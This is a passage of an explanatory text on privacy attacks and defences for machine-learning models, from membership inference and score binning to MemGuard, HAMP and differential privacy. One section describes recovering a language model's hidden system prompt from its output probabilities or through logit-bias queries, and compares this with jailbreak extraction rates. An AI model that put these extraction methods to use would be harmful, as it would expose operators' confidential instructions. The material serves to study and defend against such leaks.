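Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, test whether a model's training data contained any information about a given person or organisation, rather than whether it contained a particular text. They supply a few clues, question the model in several ways modelled on police interviews, and compare the answers. For people, the AUC reached 0.97 from text alone. The theory behind the method assumes that a model never produces correct facts about someone absent from its training data, except those in the prompt. This assumption is too strong, because real models can guess a nationality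 from a surname. The method also does not show which document the model learned from.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

Companies often place hidden instructions before the user's text. These instructions are a private input, like the lactate level behind a risk score, and all of them affect the next-token probabilities. Morris and colleagues replaced single words in Wikipedia passages with synonyms and looked at the probabilities many words later. The likely next tokens hardly changed, but the probabilities of unlikely ones still changed in their smaller digits.

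To exploit this, they trained a network with 222 million parameters to reconstruct a prompt from a list of 32,000 probabilities, using 2.3 million example prompts of up to 64 tokens each. A 64-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 contains at most 958 bits of information. A single list has ample room for that, with 512,000 bits at 16 bits per probability, whereas one generated token carries at most 15 bits.

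The next table gives the share of prompts that each method recovered word for word. The text-based method used a similar network trained on the model's generated answers, and Morris and colleagues tested it only on the chat model. The last column gives the result for the best of 20 "jailbreaks", messages that try to make the model repeat its instructions.

| Target and type of prompt | From probabilities | From generated text | Best jailbreak |
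|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, mixed instructions | 26.6% | Not tested | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat, mixed instructions | 23.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2, programming tasks | 10.5% | Not tested | 61.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat, programming tasks | 8.2% | Not tested | 0% |

Generated text revealed most of the prompts' content, but never their exact wording. On a measure of how many tokens the recovered and real prompts share, the text-based method scored 65% and the probability-based one 76%, a smaller gap than their exact-recovery rates of 0% and 23.4% suggest. For the company that wrote the prompt, losing the content may be nearly as bad as losing the exact wording.

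Jailbreaks also use only text, and on the plain Llama 2 the best one did better than the attack that uses probabilities. Morris and colleagues picked it after seeing the results, so its score is biased upward, and the average jailbreak recovered only 5.4% of the mixed instructions. No jailbreak recovered a prompt word for word from the chat model, which had instructions to keep its prompt secret. But its probabilities were almost as revealing as those of the plain model, so training a model to refuse such requests does little to protect a prompt if the service also returns probabilities.

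A service that returns only the chosen token but accepts a logit bias gives about as much protection as one that returns every token's probability. At 3.7 queries per token, an attacker would need about 118,000 queries to rebuild Llama 2's full list of probabilities, and could then use the same network. If the service runs an unmodified open model, the attacker can also check a guessed prompt by running it on their own copy of the model and comparing the probabilities.

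## Using bins as a defence, and what else must be limited

Hiding a language model's probabilities gives little protection if customers can set a logit bias. Similarly, a hospital that replaces its risk scores with categories protects patients only if it also limits other ways of getting the scores.

### What a designer can choose

A cut between two categories is useful only if someone acts differently on either side of it. If doctors order the same tests at 0.75 and 0.95, a cut at 0.85 doesn't help any patient, but it gives an attacker another boundary to measure. A designer can start from the users' decisions, as in the quantization method for typed decision models, and keep only the cuts that affect them.

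Keeping the cut-offs between bins secret stops an attacker from recovering the scale of the scores by bisection. But doctors need to know what "high risk" means, and anyone who knows the cut-offs can pass them on. The cut-offs for Epic's sepsis pop-up at one hospital are already public.

The designer can also add randomness to the answers, but honest users then get some wrong answers, and an attacker can often compensate by sending more queries.

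Limiting the number of queries per account is easy to get around because one attacker can pose as many customers, as Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out. OSLO needs only one query per record anyway. Limiting the inputs is probably more effective. If the sepsis tool reads lactate directly from the laboratory system and nobody can type in a value, an attacker can't use bisection, HopSkipJump or OSLO, which all rely on altered records. A company that sells predictions on its customers' own data can't do this.

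### When releases combine

Suppose a hospital uses two products based on the same risk score. One divides the score into categories at 0.3 and 0.6, and the other at 0.4 and 0.7. Someone who sees a patient's category in both products can place the score in one of five intervals instead of three.

| Score | Cuts at 0.3 and 0.6 | Cuts at 0.4 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Low | Low |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | Medium | Low |
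| 0.4 to 0.6 | Medium | Medium |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | High | Medium |
| Above 0.7 | High | High |

A patient rated "medium" by the first product and "low" by the second has a score between 0.3 and 0.4, a range one third as wide as the first product's middle category. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each product alone gives 1.57 bits of information about the score, and the two together give 2.17 bits.

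In general, m cuts and n cuts in different places make m + n + 1 intervals. Ten customers who each have two cuts that no other customer has could pool their answers and divide the range into 21 intervals. The hospital can avoid this by using the same cuts everywhere, or by giving the coarser product only cuts that the finer one already has, so that it adds no information for anyone who sees the finer one.

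Two versions of a model can reveal more than this, because retraining changes the scores. With the cuts above, no single score can be "high" in one version and "low" in the other, so getting both answers for a patient shows that the model's estimate has changed.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, found that comparing a model's scores before and after fairness training can expose private attributes. They trained networks to detect smiles in photographs, using data in which nine out of ten people had the same gender, and then retrained them with a method that makes predictions fairer. An attacker who tried to infer each person's gender from the smile score was right 56.5% of the time with the original model's scores, 47.5% with the fairer model's and 75.2% with both. Fairness training moves the scores of the majority and minority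 groups differently, so the change in a person's score is a clue to their group.

Access to both versions also helped with membership inference. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio attack identified 0.6% of members using the original model, 0.2% using the fairer one and 1.2% using both. The gain varied widely between datasets. On another set of faces, using both versions raised the accuracy of gender inference only from 51.9% to 53.4%.

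These attackers had continuous scores. If both versions of the model used the same bins, an attacker would see only the changes that moved a score into a different bin, which should weaken the attack. Tian and colleagues suggest rounding the scores, returning only labels, or publishing only the fairer model's predictions, but they did not measure how well any of these would work.

### Disguising the scores

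Some defences return a full list of scores but alter them to hide who was in the training data. In *MemGuard* (2019), the defender trains its own membership attack. It then looks for a small change to each list of scores that makes this attack fail, and applies the change with a calculated probability. The version that Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested could change the scores in any way that left the predicted label the same.

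MemGuard reduced the accuracy of the score attack on the purchase, location and hospital data from between 84% and 93% to exactly 50%, the same as guessing. The label attack, which uses noisy copies, was as accurate as before, at between 80% and 89%. By the simulation argument, a defence that never changes the label can't protect better than publishing only the label.

The 50% figure should have raised suspicion, because the gap attack needs only one label and was right 67% to 74% of the time on the same models. An attacker with scores can always run the gap attack, so a score attack that does worse is a bad attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues explain that earlier tests had tuned the attacks on shadow models without MemGuard, where high scores still indicated membership.

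Yang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification*, pass the scores through a second network trained on the model's answers to non-members. This network makes every answer look like a typical answer to a non-member. On purchase data, it reduced the accuracy of an attack that used both scores and labels from 70.4% to 58.1%. The gap attack stayed at 57.9%, so the defence removed almost everything the scores revealed beyond the label but did not reduce what the label itself revealed.

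Purification was more useful for protecting private inputs. When an attacker tried to reconstruct a photograph from a face classifier's scores for it, purification made the average error about four times as large. A label helps the attacker much less here than in membership inference, because it identifies the person but reveals very little about the particular photograph.

*Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2024) introduced HAMP, which changes both how the model is trained and which scores it returns. During training, the target for the correct class might be 60% instead of 100%, and overly confident predictions are penalised. When a user sends a query, the service also runs the model on a random input and returns that input's scores, rearranged to match the ranking of the real ones. If a patient's real scores are 0.87 for sepsis, 0.09 for pneumonia and 0.04 for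 flu, and the random input's scores are 0.26, 0.41 and 0.33, the doctor sees 0.41 for sepsis, 0.33 for pneumonia and 0.26 for flu.

Across five datasets, the strongest attack found an average of 13.5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% on undefended models, 6.7% with MemGuard and 0.8% with HAMP. HAMP lowered accuracy by only 0.46 points. On the purchase data, Chen and Pattabiraman also tested the parts separately:

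| Defence | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|
| None | 14.37% |
| Replaced scores only | 8.51% |
| Changed training only | 1.86% |
| Both | 0.40% |

The changed training provided most of the protection. It also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 18.5 points to 10, which reduced what an attacker can learn from the labels. Replacing the scores cannot do this. The replacement scores come from a random input, so only their ranking carries information about the patient. The service could publish the ranking alone, which would give the same privacy without misleading numbers.

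In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) retested HAMP on CIFAR-10. The standard likelihood ratio attack found 2.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A label-only attack found almost three times as many. It queried the model with 18 shifted or flipped copies of each image and used shadow models to learn which pattern of right and wrong labels indicated that the specific image was a member.

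The result was much worse for the most exposed records. Aerni and colleagues added deliberately mislabelled images to the training data, and at the same false positive rate an attacker could identify about 30% of them. No change to the scores can hide this kind of exposure, because a network trained on a photograph of a person labelled "truck" may classify it as a truck, while other networks almost never will. On undefended networks, the likelihood ratio attack found only 4% of all members, but it found the single most exposed image in 99.9% of the models trained on it.

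*Purifier* (2022), a successor to purification, also tries to protect the labels by giving some training records the second most likely label instead of the first. The share of training records it changes is (training accuracy − test accuracy) / training accuracy. A model that is right on all its training records and 84% of new ones would change the labels of 16% of its training records. It would then be right on 84% of both, so the gap attack would have no advantage.

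An attacker who judges each record separately could still do well. Almost every model labels a textbook case of sepsis correctly, so a wrong answer would be strong evidence that the service had swapped the label of a training record. That evidence would be weaker if the service also changed the answers for many similar non-members. Either way, the service would deliberately give wrong answers to some of the patients whose data built the model.

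Researchers still propose defences that change only the scores. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) proposes adding noise to the logits and loss of models that detect security flaws in code, while leaving their predictions unchanged. This would not hinder an attacker who uses only those predictions.

### One record can tip an answer

Differential privacy limits every possible attack, including ones nobody has thought of. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. A method satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

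Pr[output from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output from D′ is in S] + δ,

where δ is a small allowance for failure, often 0.00001.

Binning alone doesn't meet this condition, however wide the bins. With the 71-year-old's other readings, the sepsis model switches to "high risk" at a lactate level of 1.898. Suppose that training involves no random choices, and that retraining the model without one particular patient's record would move this threshold to 1.902. An invented patient with the same other readings and a lactate level of 1.900 would then be labelled "high risk" with probability 1 if the omitted patient's record was in the training data, and with probability 0 if it wasn't. The condition becomes 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, which is false for every ε unless δ is 1, and that value gives no privacy guarantee.

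Wider bins have fewer boundaries, so adding or removing one training record moves fewer inputs into a different bin. But an attacker who knows all the other training records can train the model with and without the target record, find an input that the two versions put in different bins, and learn from a single query whether the record was used.

Randomising the scores doesn't protect the label if the method leaves the label unchanged. *One Parameter Defense* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses a differentially private method that changes the scores but keeps their order, so the model loses no accuracy. If a training record changes which class comes first, the label still changes with certainty, so a guarantee for the scores can't extend to that record's effect on the label.

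### Adding noise to answers or to training

An owner can guarantee differential privacy by adding enough noise to the score before binning it, a method called private prediction. Suppose one training record can change any patient's logit by at most 0.005. Adding Laplace noise with a scale of 0.005 then makes a single answer differentially private with ε = 1. The 71-year-old's logit is 1.082 above the cut-off, so noise this small would practically never change her category.

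Keeping the total ε at 1 requires more noise as the number of answers grows. For 100 answers, the noise scale must rise to 0.5, and the patient loses her "high risk" label 6% of the time. For 1,000 answers, the scale is 5 and she loses it 40% of the time. Allowing a small δ helps, because the noise then grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) describes the resulting limit as an inference budget. If each customer has a separate budget of ε = 1, ten customers who pool their answers weaken the guarantee to ε = 10.

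A less wasteful method splits the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each. Each model votes for a label, and the service picks a label at random, strongly favouring those with more votes. One person's record affects only one model, so it can change only one vote.

The alternative is to add the noise during training. If the parameters satisfy the condition above, so does anything the owner calculates from them, including scores and bins. This is because a patient's binned answer is "high risk" exactly when the parameters belong to the set that produces that answer, and the guarantee already covers every set of parameters. The owner can therefore answer any number of queries, or publish the model, without weakening the guarantee. This holds only if the later steps don't use the private data again. Cut-offs fitted to the training patients, for example, would need their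 own share of the privacy budget.

*The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) compared voting with private training. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, voting was more accurate for a simple model of handwritten digits until the service had to answer about 80 queries, after which private training was more accurate. With a small positive δ, private training was at least as accurate from the first query. For a deeper network on CIFAR-10, private training overtook voting at about five queries.

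The comparison probably favoured voting unfairly. The voting rule weights each label by e^(β × votes) and sets β to ε divided by the number of answers. With one answer, ε = 1 and three models, a change from a 3–0 vote to a 2–1 vote raises the losing label's probability from 4.7% to 26.9%. That is a factor of 5.7, but ε = 1 allows a factor of only 2.7. Halving β would restore the privacy guarantee but make the answers less accurate.

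Private training can also make a model much less accurate. Even at ε = 5, the best private CIFAR-10 model that van der Maaten and Hannun tested was at least 30% less accurate than the ordinary one. In Chen and Pattabiraman's experiments, training with ε = 4 cut the share of members found to 0.36%, but accuracy fell by 24 points. Choquette-Choo and colleagues got the best balance between privacy and accuracy by starting from a network pretrained on other data.

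Owners who need high accuracy sometimes use the same training method with very little noise. Aerni and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way that was slightly more accurate than HAMP and leaked about a tenth as much on the most exposed records. The network's ε was over 3,000, which is too large to give any practical privacy guarantee. The evidence that it protects privacy therefore comes from experiments, as it does for HAMP, but these experiments were much stricter than the ones HAMP originally passed.

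Differentially private training doesn't protect the patient whose score the hospital releases today, and it doesn't prevent extraction. Binning the scores can still help that patient, but if an attacker chooses the inputs, binning mostly increases the number of queries extraction takes.

### What users and auditors lose

Tian and colleagues argue that returning only labels makes some systems much less useful. Doctors may choose a treatment according to how confident the model is, lenders and insurers may need a probability, and a recommendation service has to rank its items. If ten patients are all labelled "high risk" and only one intensive-care bed is free, the label doesn't help anyone decide who should get the bed.

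Users also lose the ability to set their own thresholds. A hospital that considers a missed case of sepsis nine times as bad as a false alarm should act when the probability is above 10%. One that considers them equally bad should act above 50%. If the service only reports whether the probability is above 70%, neither hospital can apply its threshold. The service could let each hospital choose its own threshold, but hospitals that shared their answers about the same patient could then narrow down the score.

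Bins make it harder to check whether the probabilities are right. An auditor with the scores can check whether about 90% of the patients who scored about 0.9 had sepsis. With categories, the auditor can only check the "high risk" group as a whole. If 80% of that group had sepsis, that fits a category that runs from 0.7 to 1, even if the model gave every patient in the group a score of 0.99.

Some fairness tests need only the model's labels. For example, an auditor who knows the patients' real outcomes can compare how often the model misses sepsis in men and in women. But labels don't show how far each score is from the cut-off. If most of the women score just above it and most of the men far above it, raising the cut-off slightly would affect the women much more.

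Query limits also hinder auditors, who need roughly 1,700 patients in each group to measure the difference between two error rates of about 10% to within two percentage points. Publishing only the latest version of a model would stop attacks that compare versions, but Tian and colleagues note that organisations often have to keep old versions for audits.

Auditors who test privacy also need more access than the public. Someone who ran only the standard score attack on HAMP would have missed about two thirds of the members that the label attack found. An owner can give auditors the original scores or the parameters under a contract, but must then guard that access as carefully as the training data.
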